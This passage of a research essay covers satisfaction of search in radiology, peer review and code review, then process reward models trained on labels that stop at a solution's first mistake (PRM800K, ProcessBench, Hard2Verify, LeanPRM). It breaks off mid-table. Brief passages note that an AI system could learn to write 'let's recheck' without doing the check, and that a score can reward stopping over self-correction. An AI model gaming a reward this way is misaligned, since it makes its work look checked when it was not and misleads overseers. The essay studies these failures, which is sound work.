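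*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that study and describes a new experiment that could measure search time alone. The researchers hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and told participants that each picture contained none, one or two. Some faces were easy to spot and others well camouflaged. Each main scene came in three versions, with the easy face, the hard face or both, and each participant saw one version. The researchers subtracted the time participants spent reporting a find.

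Sixty members of the public searched pictures for faces. They found 58.3% of the hard faces that were alone in a picture, but only 48.1% of the same faces when there was also an easy one. They searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up when they missed a hard face on its own, but for 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face and missed the hard one. After finding a single easy face, some people kept searching for 2 seconds and others for 21. Those who searched longer found more of the hard faces in other pictures (a correlation of 0.54).

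Eighteen radiologists did a shorter version of the experiment. They found 68.5% of the hard faces when these appeared alone and 50% when an easy one was also present, and they stopped searching sooner after finding a face. The sample was less than half the size Hollingworth and colleagues had calculated they needed, and the radiologists were looking for faces in forests rather than reading medical images. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that people sometimes stop too soon, and that expertise in searching images doesn't prevent it.

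Some of the early stopping may have been sensible. Each member of the public saw 36 pictures with an easy face, a third of which also had a hard one, and 24 without an easy face, half of which had a hard one. Finding an easy face therefore made it less likely that there was a hard one to find. Nobody told the participants these proportions, but they could have formed a rough idea as they went along. In an earlier experiment by Stothart and Brockmole, which Adamo and colleagues describe, people who expected a second target searched for longer after finding the first. A reader who expects a bad proof to contain only one error will presumably stop sooner than one who expects several.

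Sensible or not, the drop in detection distorts any count of errors. Let *a* be a reader's chance of finding an error at each step before the first find, and *b* the chance afterwards. Haldane's estimate from the second error then averages

*ab* ln(*a*/*b*) / (*a* − *b*)

instead of *a*. If *b* is lower than *a* by as much as the radiologists' detection rate fell, the estimate is about 15% too low, in addition to whatever the reader would have missed anyway.

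### Looking without seeing

Stopping early can't explain why people miss things they looked straight at. *Grabbing Your Attention*, a thesis (Adamo, 2016), compares two eye-tracking studies. Radiologists reading chest X-rays had never looked at 8% of the targets they missed after a first find, compared with 55% for people searching for letter shapes on a screen. Some of the difference may be because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to appear, whereas the letter shapes could be anywhere.

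One explanation for the other misses is that the first find uses up attention. In *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* (2013), Adamo, Cain and Mitroff tracked the eye movements of 28 people searching for T shapes among L shapes. Participants detected 85.1% of faint Ts when there was no other T, and 69.5% after they had found a darker one. They missed a faint T more often when their eyes reached it about 0.14 to 0.4 seconds after leaving the dark one than when they reached it around a second later. Psychologists knew of a similar lapse, the attentional blink, from experiments that flash items in quick succession. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff proposed renaming the whole effect "subsequent search misses" because satisfaction seemed to have little to do with it.

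The gap between 85.1% and 69.5% is probably larger than the true effect. The 69.5% figure includes only trials in which participants found the dark T first. This excludes trials in which the faint T was easy enough to find first, so the remaining trials are harder than average. Adamo and colleagues report that correcting for this selection reduced the effect in one data set from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.95. Hollingworth and colleagues made a similar correction and still found an effect. After finding an easy face, participants found 46.2% of the hard ones, compared with an expected 55.4%.

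Memory load might explain why someone misses an error two pages after the first, whereas a lapse of less than half a second can't. Adamo and colleagues describe experiments in which people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared as soon as they found it. When researchers stopped a search at the first find and later showed the same display without that target, people found the second target as often as if it had always been alone. A reader who doubts step 3 of a proof likewise has to remember the doubt and keep track of which later steps depend on that step. Correcting the step and reading the new version from the start might remove that burden, but this is a guess based on experiments with letter shapes.

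People may also miss a second item because they look for more of whatever they have just found. Biggs and colleagues tested this with simulated airport baggage and nearly 100 kinds of target. Participants were less likely to miss the second item if it was identical to the first, had the same colour, or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets. They still missed some identical items, so this can't be the only cause. If the same happens with arguments, someone who finds an arithmetic error will go on to check the other sums and be more likely to overlook a missing premise.

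More recently, the effect in chest X-rays seems to have changed. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) had 20 radiologists read 64 images twice, with and without an added nodule. The nodule made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities, but it didn't make them less accurate at detecting those abnormalities or shorten their search. Berbaum and colleagues don't know why the effect changed. When they reanalysed their early data, they found the same reluctance alongside the loss of accuracy.

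I expect this reluctance to be common among people who judge arguments. A referee with one solid objection can leave out three doubtful ones, and the written review will then list fewer errors than the referee noticed.

In other respects, radiology is a poor guide to judging arguments. A radiologist has to report every important abnormality because the patient may need treatment for each, whereas one fatal flaw is enough to reject an argument that needs every step to hold. The steps of an argument also depend on one another in a way that lesions don't. An error in step 3 can make step 5 wrong too, and a reader who understands the first error may find the second easier to see.

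The comparison is closest when the first finding is a mistake. Hollingworth and colleagues point out that satisfaction of search is especially dangerous when the first "abnormality" is a false alarm and the radiologist then misses a cancer. In the reservoir example, a reader who wrongly objects to the 150 litres may never ask about the paper mill. In *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum and Caldwell found that computer prompts did not counteract satisfaction of search even when they always pointed to a genuine lesion, so an AI critic that points out a real error may not keep people from missing others.

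### Referees and planted errors

Journal referees read long arguments and recommend whether to accept them. Researchers have tested referees by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many they report.

Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote a fake report of a clinical trial in which propranolol supposedly relieved migraine. They put in 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to all the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 203 who returned a review, 199 made a recommendation:

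| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors reported | Minor errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17.3% | 11.8% |
| Revise | 67 | 29.6% | 22.0% |
| Reject | 117 | 39.1% | 25.2% |

About two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

The reviewers who rejected the paper listed the most errors, with about four major and three minor ones on average. Their lists should have been short if they had stopped at the first decisive flaw. They also reported more minor errors than anyone else, although one would expect a reviewer to leave those out after finding a reason to reject the paper.

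This doesn't prove that none of them stopped early. Careful reviewers find more errors and are also more likely to reject a bad paper, so this difference in care could hide a tendency to stop. But stopping after a rejection can't explain why the reviewers who asked for revisions left out about 70% of the major errors. They had every reason to list all the problems they saw, since they were telling the authors what to fix.

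Reviewers in studies at the *British Medical Journal* caught a similarly small share of errors. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted. The 221 people who reviewed it each commented on two of the eight weaknesses on average.

In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) describe a larger test with 607 reviewers and three papers. They put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, and they found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 major errors. Again, reviewers who rejected a paper found more errors than those who didn't. More than 60% of those who rejected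 it reported that the randomisation was biased, compared with under 40% of the others.

The spread of the scores is also evidence against reviewers simply stopping at the first error, since each would then have reported at most one. The lowest of the three averages, 2.58, had a standard deviation of 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally able and had found each error independently, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4. So some reviewers were much more thorough or skilled than others.

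Most of the reviewers don't seem to have dismissed the papers at a glance, either. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, reports that in the journal's trial of reviewer training, reviewers spent an average of nearly two hours on a paper, and training did not change that. The times varied widely, so some reviewers may have stopped quickly. Detection is also low in papers without planted errors. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real randomised trials in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies.

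The studies suggest that referees' reports omit errors mostly because referees fail to detect them, and to an unknown extent because referees sensibly stop early. A better experiment could separate these causes by borrowing Berbaum's design and sending out two versions of a manuscript that differ only in whether a fatal flaw appears early. If reviewers report fewer of the later errors in the version with the fatal flaw, the flaw must have affected either how they read or what they wrote down.

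To find out which, the researchers could show the reviewers the later passages again and ask whether they had noticed anything wrong. Those who had noticed an error but left it out were reporting selectively. The researchers could also record how long each page stayed on the screen, to see who had stopped reading. They could pay a second group to list every error, whatever their verdict, to measure how much of the shortfall a change of instructions could remove. That last comparison is probably the most useful for someone who wants to use reviews as training data, because changing the instructions is also the cheapest remedy.

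### Where the error is, and what other reviewers have said

Studies of code review provide evidence about the effect of position, which the studies of referees lack. Before a change goes into a program, other developers usually read it and comment. Tools such as GitHub show them the changed files in alphabetical order, which is unrelated to where the problems are.

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli, 2022) analysed comments on 219,476 proposed changes from 138 Java projects. Files that appeared earlier received more comments, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as the number of added lines. This could be because developers put their most error-prone code in files whose names sort early, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 participants to review a change with two unrelated defects in separate files, and swapped the positions of those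 files for half the participants.

Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds that a participant would find the other were 64% lower when its file came last. A 64% drop in odds is a smaller drop in probability. For example, if 60% of reviewers would find the defect when its file came first, about 35% would find it when the file came last. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) restates the result as reviewers being 64% more likely to detect bugs in the first file, which is a different quantity and leaves out the defect that was unaffected.

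Readers may also miss errors late in a document because they are tired or have less room in memory by then, even if they haven't found an earlier error. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) mentions declining attention and working memory as suggested explanations. The skipping that De Langis and colleagues recorded among raters of AI responses fits the same pattern. If people read late material less carefully and also stop at the first flaw, both effects will bunch the recorded errors near the beginning, even if the AI system makes errors evenly throughout.

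Fregnan's experiment doesn't show how large the position effect would be in a proof. A reviewer can understand one file without having read the others closely, whereas someone who skims the last page of a proof may still know from the earlier pages what that page has to contain. The files can also go in any order, so a tool could show them to each reviewer in a different order to average out the position effect. That would also work for the sections of some reports, but not for a proof, which would be unreadable in random order.

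It is also unclear how much a reviewer's attention to a file improves the code. A reviewer can leave many comments and still miss the serious bug, so *Does Order Matter?* assesses effectiveness separately from review activity. It examines whether a file's position is associated with later bug fixes, which are a rough sign of defects that got through review.

Code reviewers can usually see earlier reviewers' comments, so one person's first finding may influence what others find. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested this with 85 developers. Some saw an existing comment pointing out one bug in code that contained another of the same type. The comment made them more likely to find the second bug if it was a type reviewers don't normally look for, but made no difference if the type was familiar. Neither kind of comment made them worse at finding other types of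 bugs.

So the developers were more likely to find similar errors, as the baggage experiments would predict, but without the drawback. One possible reason is that the comment came from someone else, which may leave a reader less satisfied than finding an error themselves. Another is that programmers know code often has several bugs, and their job is to get the change into a fit state, so one bug is rarely a reason to stop. A rater who has to pick the better of two AI answers is in a different position, because a comment that one answer contains an error may be enough to decide.

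### When errors become rare

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which searchers detected about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 70% when only 1% of the images did. This prevalence effect worries radiologists because cancer appears in 1% or fewer of screening mammograms.

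The effect matters for AI because the people who check AI output will see fewer errors as the systems improve. Suppose the same detection rates applied to these checkers, and a system went from one faulty answer in two to one in a hundred. The share of all answers that contain an undetected fault would fall from 3.5% to 0.3%, or about 12-fold, while the faults themselves would become 50 times rarer. The fault rate in the checkers' records would fall from 46.5% to 0.7%, or about 66-fold, which overstates the improvement.

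Those numbers are only an illustration, since searching an image takes seconds and checking a proof can take days. The cause of the effect also matters. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that they miss far fewer of them when they can correct their answers. On that account, many misses are hasty responses that the searcher would correct if given the chance. Someone who spends an hour on a proof has plenty of time to reconsider before giving a verdict, so haste may be less of a problem there, but boredom may be more of one. A person who has read forty sound reports in a row has good reason to expect the next to be sound, and may well skim it.

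A reader who finds one flaw in the work of a very reliable system also has little reason to expect another. In Stothart and Brockmole's experiment, people with low expectations searched for less time. Rejecting an argument at the first error might therefore become more common as systems improve, even though it saves less reading.

A developer could plant known errors in some of the answers it sends to raters, as the journal researchers did with their manuscripts. This would keep errors from becoming too rare. It would also measure how many errors the raters miss, but only for errors like the planted ones. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, distinguish misses due to chance from misses that tend to recur when the same display is shown again, because something about the display makes the target hard to find. A second reader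 will often catch what the first missed by chance. But if AI systems make errors that are hard to find in this way, several careful readers could all miss the same flaw, and their agreement would look like evidence that the argument was sound.

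## Labelling AI solutions only up to the first mistake

In 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a large set of AI-written solutions to maths problems, labelled by people. For most of the data, the labellers were instructed to stop as soon as they marked a step as wrong, whereas the radiologists, referees and programmers in the earlier experiments were supposed to report every problem they found.

OpenAI collected the labels to test process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a solution. The alternative, outcome supervision, gives feedback only on the final result. A reward model trained on outcomes must infer where a wrong solution went wrong, and it learns to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared such a model with a process reward model, which estimates the probability that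 each step is correct.

### How the labelling worked

A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, one step per line, and labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct and moves the solution forward, and a negative step is wrong or unreasonable. Lightman and colleagues describe the neutral label in two ways. In one place, they say it covers ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In their summary of the labelling instructions, it covers steps that are correct, reasonable and easy to verify but make no progress, and anything worse is negative. A subtly misleading step would be neutral under the first description and probably negative under the second. Since a negative label ended the task, this choice could also affect whether anyone labelled the rest of the solution.

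Data collection had two phases. In phase 1, labellers saw several candidates for the next step and marked each one, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate. If every candidate was negative, labellers could write a step themselves. This was slow because some solutions had long runs of neutral steps and others needed constant correction. Phase 1 produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the total.

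In phase 2, the AI system wrote whole solutions in advance, and the labeller went through the steps in order, stopping at the first negative one. Like phase 2, phase 1 produced no labels for reasoning that follows a mistake, because its solutions never continued from a bad step.

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping. The first is that it made the comparison with outcome supervision more straightforward. If a solution is correct, both methods indicate that every step is correct. If it is wrong, both indicate that there is a mistake somewhere, but process supervision also shows where the first one is. Labelling the steps after that would have given process supervision an even bigger information advantage.

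The other reason is that the two kinds of label take similar effort. Without an easily checked final answer, they argue, deciding whether a solution is correct is equivalent to finding its first mistake. This is roughly true for someone who reads in order. But a labeller who notices an error in step 9 before checking the earlier steps already knows that the solution is wrong, and still has to check steps 1 to 8 before marking that error as the first.

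Both reasons are about running a fair experiment on a budget. Neither implies that labels after the first mistake would be useless for training, and the first suggests they would help.

The full dataset has 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After the researchers removed quality-control questions and tasks that labellers couldn't complete, about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions remained. To take part in phase 2, labellers had to answer 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers kept mixing in test questions afterwards and dropped labellers whose quality fell too low.

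Phase 2 concentrated on solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current reward model rated highly, because it must have misrated at least one step in each. Only 13.2% of phase-2 solutions ended correctly, compared with 85.1% in phase 1, so labelling stopped at the first mistake in most of them. Labellers could also see the right final answer, though not a reference solution, so they usually knew there was an error to find. That avoids the problem of people missing errors because errors are rare, but it may also have made labellers quicker to blame the first step that looked odd.

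The resulting reward model scored a solution by multiplying its step probabilities together. When it picked the best of many solutions to each problem, it chose one with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, more than either a majority vote or a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models had been trained on very different data, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model, instead of humans, labelled the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data. The test problems are no longer hard for leading AI systems. The study's most lasting influence is probably the convention of labelling solutions only up to the first mistake.

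### How well people agree on the first mistake

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) used the same convention for BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 AI solutions to puzzles such as putting words in alphabetical order or tracking objects as people swap them. For four of the five kinds of puzzle, human annotators marked each step as correct or incorrect and skipped everything after the first incorrect one. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.979 and 0.998 (1 is perfect agreement).

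Agreement was much lower on harder mathematics. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked people with doctoral-level training in mathematics to find the earliest error in AI solutions, many of them to olympiad problems. The annotators didn't have to solve the problems, but when they weren't sure how a correct solution would go, they hesitated, worked more slowly and labelled less well, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

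Three annotators labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. If no three of the five gave the same answer, the researchers discarded the solution, which happened to about 30%. Among the 3,400 that remained, agreement fell as the problems got harder:

| Source of problems | First three annotators agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, correct solutions | Solutions with the right answer but a flawed step |
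|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Agreement on a flawed solution is harder to reach because all three annotators have to name the same step. When they disagreed, they may have all thought the solution was wrong but picked different steps, or some may have missed an error that others saw. Zheng and colleagues don't separate these cases. The table also leaves out the discarded solutions, so agreement on the full set was even lower.

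The last column gives a good reason to label steps instead of checking only the final answer. On the hardest problems, about half of the solutions with the right final answer contained a mistake, so a developer who rewarded right answers would often reward bad reasoning.

### Whether a step after a mistake can be correct

Tyen and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues and several later groups give a third reason for stopping, which is that it no longer makes sense to call steps correct or incorrect after an error. In an example from *ProcessBench*, a solution calculates *x* = 2 when the right value is 3. The next steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong *x*. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) call the correctness of such steps "ill-defined".

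Labelling a step "correct" is difficult because the word can mean that the step is true or that it follows from the steps before it. Up to the first mistake, both meanings usually lead to the same label. After that, the labels can differ, but only for steps that depend on the mistake.

Suppose the invented reservoir answer contains two independent errors. Step 3 again has the multiplication error, giving 4.8 million litres a day instead of 4.5 million. Step 4 puts evaporation at 1.5 million litres a day, when the correct figure for a dry summer is 5 million. The answer then adds the two step results to get a daily loss of 6.3 million litres, multiplies by 92 days, and concludes that 320 million litres will be left, which is plenty for the pumps.

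Regardless of what happened in step 3, step 4 is false and step 6, which says there are 92 days from 1 June to 31 August, is true. The ambiguity affects only steps 5, 7 and 8, which do valid arithmetic with wrong numbers.

A labeller who stops at the first mistake records the multiplication error, which can be fixed, but never reaches the wrong evaporation figure that invalidates the conclusion. With the right numbers, the reservoir loses 9.5 million litres a day and ends the summer with 26 million, far below the 200 million that the pumps need. The labeller is right about the multiplication and right to reject the solution, but an AI system that learned to fix only the labelled error would still give a wrong answer.

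There are ways to label the later steps. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had people label every step of 200 AI responses to recent olympiad-level problems. They settled the ambiguity by decree: a step is incorrect if it contains a mistake or relies on one. Many school exams do the reverse and "carry the error forward", so that a student who makes one slip still gets the marks for valid work that follows from it. The three conventions treat the reservoir answer differently:

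| Step | PRM800K, phase 2 | Hard2Verify | Error carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Water use (wrong) | negative | incorrect | incorrect |
| 4. Evaporation (wrong) | no label | incorrect | incorrect |
| 5. Daily loss | no label | incorrect | correct |
| 6. Number of days | no label | correct | correct |
| 7. Loss over the summer | no label | incorrect | correct |
| 8. Conclusion | no label | incorrect | correct |

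Only the exam convention shows that there were two separate mistakes, but it also marks a false conclusion as correct. A labeller could avoid both problems by judging separately whether each step is true and whether it follows from what came before. That would be more work, but both questions are well defined.

Jia and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling prefixes (everything up to a given step). A label records whether the prefix contains an error, and if one prefix does, every longer one does too. This definition is consistent, but the labels after the first error add no information. In the reservoir answer, they would be the same whether or not step 4 was wrong.

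### What labelling every step costs

For *Hard2Verify*, 52 annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or related fields, labelled 1,860 steps. The average response took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review. The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. PRM800K has over 400 times as many labels, so checking them all this way would have been infeasible, although its problems were much easier to check.

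The annotators marked 780 steps as incorrect. The accuracy figures that Pandit and colleagues report for AI graders imply that 158 of the 200 responses contained an error, so labelling only the first mistake in each would have recorded 158 of the 780 incorrect steps, or about a fifth. It is unclear how much information this would have lost, because the strict rule also counts steps that only inherit an earlier error. The other 622 steps could all be of that kind, or many could be new mistakes. The 500 hours of expert work didn't produce a count of new mistakes, because the labels didn't distinguish them from inherited ones.

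Pandit and colleagues also found that asking an AI grader about every step can make it better at finding the first mistake. They compared a prompt that asked directly for the first incorrect step with one that asked for a verdict on each step, from which they took the first "incorrect". On a scale that balances accuracy on flawed and correct responses, the second prompt raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8. The researchers suspect that this prompt makes the grader inspect each step more closely. But several weaker graders scored lower with it, and one fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with human labellers, who might benefit from paying closer attention or just get tired.

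### Recovering what the labels leave out

Phase-2 labels in PRM800K are censored, meaning they give no information about anything after the point where the labeller stopped. This limited how many PRM800K solutions Zheng and colleagues could count as test cases for finding errors. They counted only 90, all from phase 1, because the phase-2 test solutions all end at the earliest error.

Censoring also affects what a reward model learns. Lightman and colleagues' model had no labelled examples of steps that come after a mistake, but it had to score every step of every solution. Multiplying the probabilities limits the problem, since one step with a score near zero gives the whole solution a score near zero, whatever comes later. The gap matters more when the model scores the first mistake as correct. It might still give a low score to an independent error such as the evaporation figure, because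 that looks much like any other first error. It is less clear how it would score steps that build on the mistake, since its training labels covered none of them. If two solutions are both wrong, the labels also don't show which one is closer to being right.

A developer could recover much of the missing information with few extra labels by having labellers continue past the first mistake on a random subset of solutions. Suppose 1,000 flawed solutions have 20 steps each, and the first mistake comes at step 8 on average. Stopping there takes 8,000 labels, and labelling the remaining steps would take another 12,000. If the labelling software instead picks one in ten of these solutions at random for labellers to finish, that adds only about 1,200.

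Let π be the chance of continuing, here 0.1. The estimated number of later errors in all the solutions is

(later errors found in the continued solutions) / π

This is unbiased because each later error enters the sum with probability π and counts 1/π times, so it contributes 1 on average. If 40 of the 100 continued solutions contain a second independent error, the developer can estimate that about 40% of all flawed solutions do, give or take 10 percentage points. In training, the developer could weight each later label tenfold, so that steps after a mistake count as much as they would with full labelling.

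The software has to make the choice, because labellers who chose for themselves would probably continue on the short or interesting solutions. It should also announce the choice only after the labeller has marked the first mistake. Someone who knew in advance that an error would mean twelve more steps of work would have a reason not to find one. (The usual rule has the opposite problem if labellers earn a fixed amount per solution, since the quickest way to finish is to object to something early.)

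The radiology experiments also suggest that people tend to miss things after finding the first one, so a labeller who continued past the first mistake would probably undercount later errors. A new labeller could check the rest of the solution, with the first mistake pointed out and corrected. They would need separate labels for new errors and for steps that are wrong only because of the first mistake.

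### Solutions that correct themselves

A solution can also recover from its first mistake. In one of Tyen and colleagues' examples, an AI system has to sort four words. The annotated mistake is in the fourth step, which leaves out "hypochlorite", but the fifth step lists all four words in the right order. Of the 45 logical deduction puzzles in the set with the right final answer, at least 39 had a step that annotators marked as wrong, though some of those answers may have been lucky.

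Recovery from mistakes became much more common when developers trained AI systems to reason at length before answering, because these systems often go back over their work and fix errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, argue that reward models trained on first-error labels are badly suited to this kind of reasoning. They tested three such models on two sets of solutions that all reached the right final answer. Every step was correct in the first set, while each solution in the second made a mistake and then corrected it. The best reward model accepted 98% of the first set and 88% of the second. For the other two, acceptance fell from 93% to 59% and from 79% to 27%. Part of the drop may be because solutions containing mistakes probably come from harder problems.

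Yang and colleagues label the steps after a mistake with two rules:

- **Error propagation:** a step that builds on an earlier mistake, without correcting it or trying a new approach, is incorrect.
- **Error cessation:** a step that corrects the mistake, or starts a new approach that is free of errors, is correct.

In their worked example, five runners have covered different distances in different times, and the question is who had the second highest average speed. Briana ran 4 units of distance in 2.5 units of time, a speed of 1.6. Only Evelyn, at 3.6, was faster. The AI system takes eleven steps:

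1. Steps 1 to 4 set out the problem correctly.
2. Step 5 divides the wrong way round and gives Briana a speed of 0.625.
3. Steps 6 and 7 use that figure and put Carla, whose speed was about 1.22, in second place.
4. Step 8 announces a recheck, repeats the same division and declares the figures correct.
5. Step 9 notices that 4 divided by 2.5 can't be less than 1 and changes the answer to Briana.
6. Steps 10 and 11 confirm it.

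Under the two rules, steps 5 to 8 are incorrect and steps 9 to 11 are correct. A first-error labeller would mark step 5 and stop, so the record would be the same even if the system had answered "Carla". A reward model that multiplies step probabilities would also reject the solution. If it gave step 5 a 2% chance of being correct, the whole solution could score no more than 2%, and steps 9 to 11 could only lower the score. An AI system trained on that score alone would therefore do better to stop writing than to correct itself.

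Step 8 shows why labellers can't give credit for a phrase like "let's recheck" alone. An AI system trained on such labels could learn to write the phrase without doing the check.

The rules don't cover Step 6 of the reservoir answer, the number of days, because it neither builds on the earlier mistakes nor corrects them. Yang and colleagues told their AI labeller to count a step after an error as correct only if it brings a new idea or a proper correction, so the labeller would probably mark this step wrong even though it is true and independent of the earlier mistakes.

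OpenAI's o1 labelled the training data. When human annotators checked a sample, they agreed with 96.3% of its judgements, compared with 66.8% for GPT-4o. The reward model trained on these labels chose a correct answer from 64 attempts on 81.6% of 500 competition problems, while the next best reward model did so on 77.8%. The model trained on o1's labels was also the best at judging individual steps, but the test labels followed the same two rules as its training data, which put the other models at a disadvantage.

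Yang and colleagues also tested the value of the later labels more directly, by training one reward model on all the labels and another on the same solutions cut off at the first mistake. When choosing from 8 attempts, the model trained on all the labels scored 78.6% on the competition problems and the other scored 76.4%, but with 16 attempts the difference was only 0.2 points. On a harder set of 30 problems, the model trained on all the labels got one or two more right. When the researchers added solutions to the truncated data until both sets had the same number of labels, the model trained on truncated solutions did as well or better on the competition problems with 16 or more attempts, but remained slightly behind on the harder set. This suggests that labels after the first mistake help mainly by increasing the total number of labels, and that a developer with plenty of solutions could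 get most of the benefit by labelling more solutions only up to the first mistake.

Automatic labelling, by contrast, can give too much credit for recovery. A common method, Monte Carlo estimation, has an AI system finish the solution several times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, point out that a wrong step passes this test if the system later corrects it, as could happen with step 5 in the running example. A correct step can also fail because the system makes a mistake later. So the method measures whether an AI system can still reach the right answer from a given step, and the result depends on which system is used.

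Xie and colleagues used a second AI system to find the attempts that succeeded only by revising the step in question, and counted those as failures. With one of the systems they tested, this raised the labels' F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 0.52 to 0.69 when measured against the human labels in PRM800K. A developer who wants to encourage self-correction needs to record both the error in step 5, which a Monte Carlo label can miss, and the correction in step 9, which a first-error label leaves out.

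### A stricter labeller stops sooner

The position of the first mistake also depends on what counts as one. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, October 2026) labels proofs with Lean, a program that checks formal mathematics. An AI system writes each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean's formal language, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. The ordinary-language steps before the first failure count as correct, and the failed step and all later ones count as incorrect. The method produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs with no human labelling.

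One example is a proof that, among 1,985 numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four that multiply to a perfect fourth power. Each number has one of 512 patterns of odd and even exponents, and two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 is the claim that a set of *n* such numbers therefore splits into at least (*n* − 512)/2 pairs with matching patterns, plus some left over. Lean rejects the formal version of this step, and its label is "unjustified assumption".

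AI graders placed the first mistake differently. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, and a small model trained partly on LeanPRM objected at step 5.

The claim about pairs is true, because as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a pattern and can be removed as a pair. Whether step 5 is a mistake therefore depends on how much of the argument the writer has to spell out. Step 6 has a more definite gap, because it counts the square roots of the pairs' products, and two pairs could have the same square root. This is easy to repair, since if two pairs both multiply to *s*², their four numbers multiply to *s*⁴, as the theorem requires. A reader who rejected the proof at either step would be rejecting it over something a competent mathematician could fix in a sentence or two.

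Lean can also reject a formal step when the mathematics is sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 examine flagged steps without seeing their labels. For failures that looked like problems of formal language, Claude judged between 23 and 28 of every 30 steps sound, and the researchers removed those proofs. They kept the two largest classes of supposedly mathematical errors, but even there Claude judged 13 of 30 steps sound. A more lenient labeller would have continued past many of these steps.

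*ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. That could explain why a small AI model trained on LeanPRM scored lower on *ProcessBench* than the same model trained on PRM800K (74.9 against 83.0), although it did better on four other benchmarks. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think the difference in standards accounts for most of the gap, but they haven't tested this directly. As they trained a related model for longer, the number of times it flagged an error before the official first one rose from 158 to 379, which fits their explanation. However, part of the training data also changed during that time, so something else could have caused the rise.

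When labellers stop at the first mistake, a stricter standard also leaves more of each solution unlabelled. Suppose step 5 of a proof is true but poorly justified and step 12 is false. A strict labeller stops at step 5 and a lenient one at step 12. Both follow their instructions, but only the lenient labeller's data include the false step. A developer who combined the two datasets would train a reward model to treat step 5 as both right and wrong. If labellers read to the end and graded how serious each flaw was, the developer could decide later how serious a flaw must be to count as a mistake.

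### Process reward models in 2026

Human step labels are now one of several ways to train process reward models. In 2026 Jia and colleagues trained one using only whether final answers were right. They assume that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong, and they train the model to work out which step is wrong. On hard problems in *ProcessBench*, about half of the solutions with right final answers contained a mistake, so the final answer is a poor guide to whether the steps are right on such problems. Jia and colleagues' main analysis leaves out reasoning in which an earlier mistake is corrected, although they say that a simple change would extend the method to it.

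Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also did not use final answers. They inserted a mark after each step of a solution to place the first error at a particular point, and used an AI model's probabilities to estimate how plausible those marks were. They then trained a reward model to choose the most plausible position. The reward model identified first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same AI model did when it judged each solution separately.

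The latest general-purpose AI systems in these comparisons need no special training to find mistakes, and on difficult proofs they do much better than small specialised models. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared several, using models with 4 billion parameters for the specialised ones:

| Grader | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
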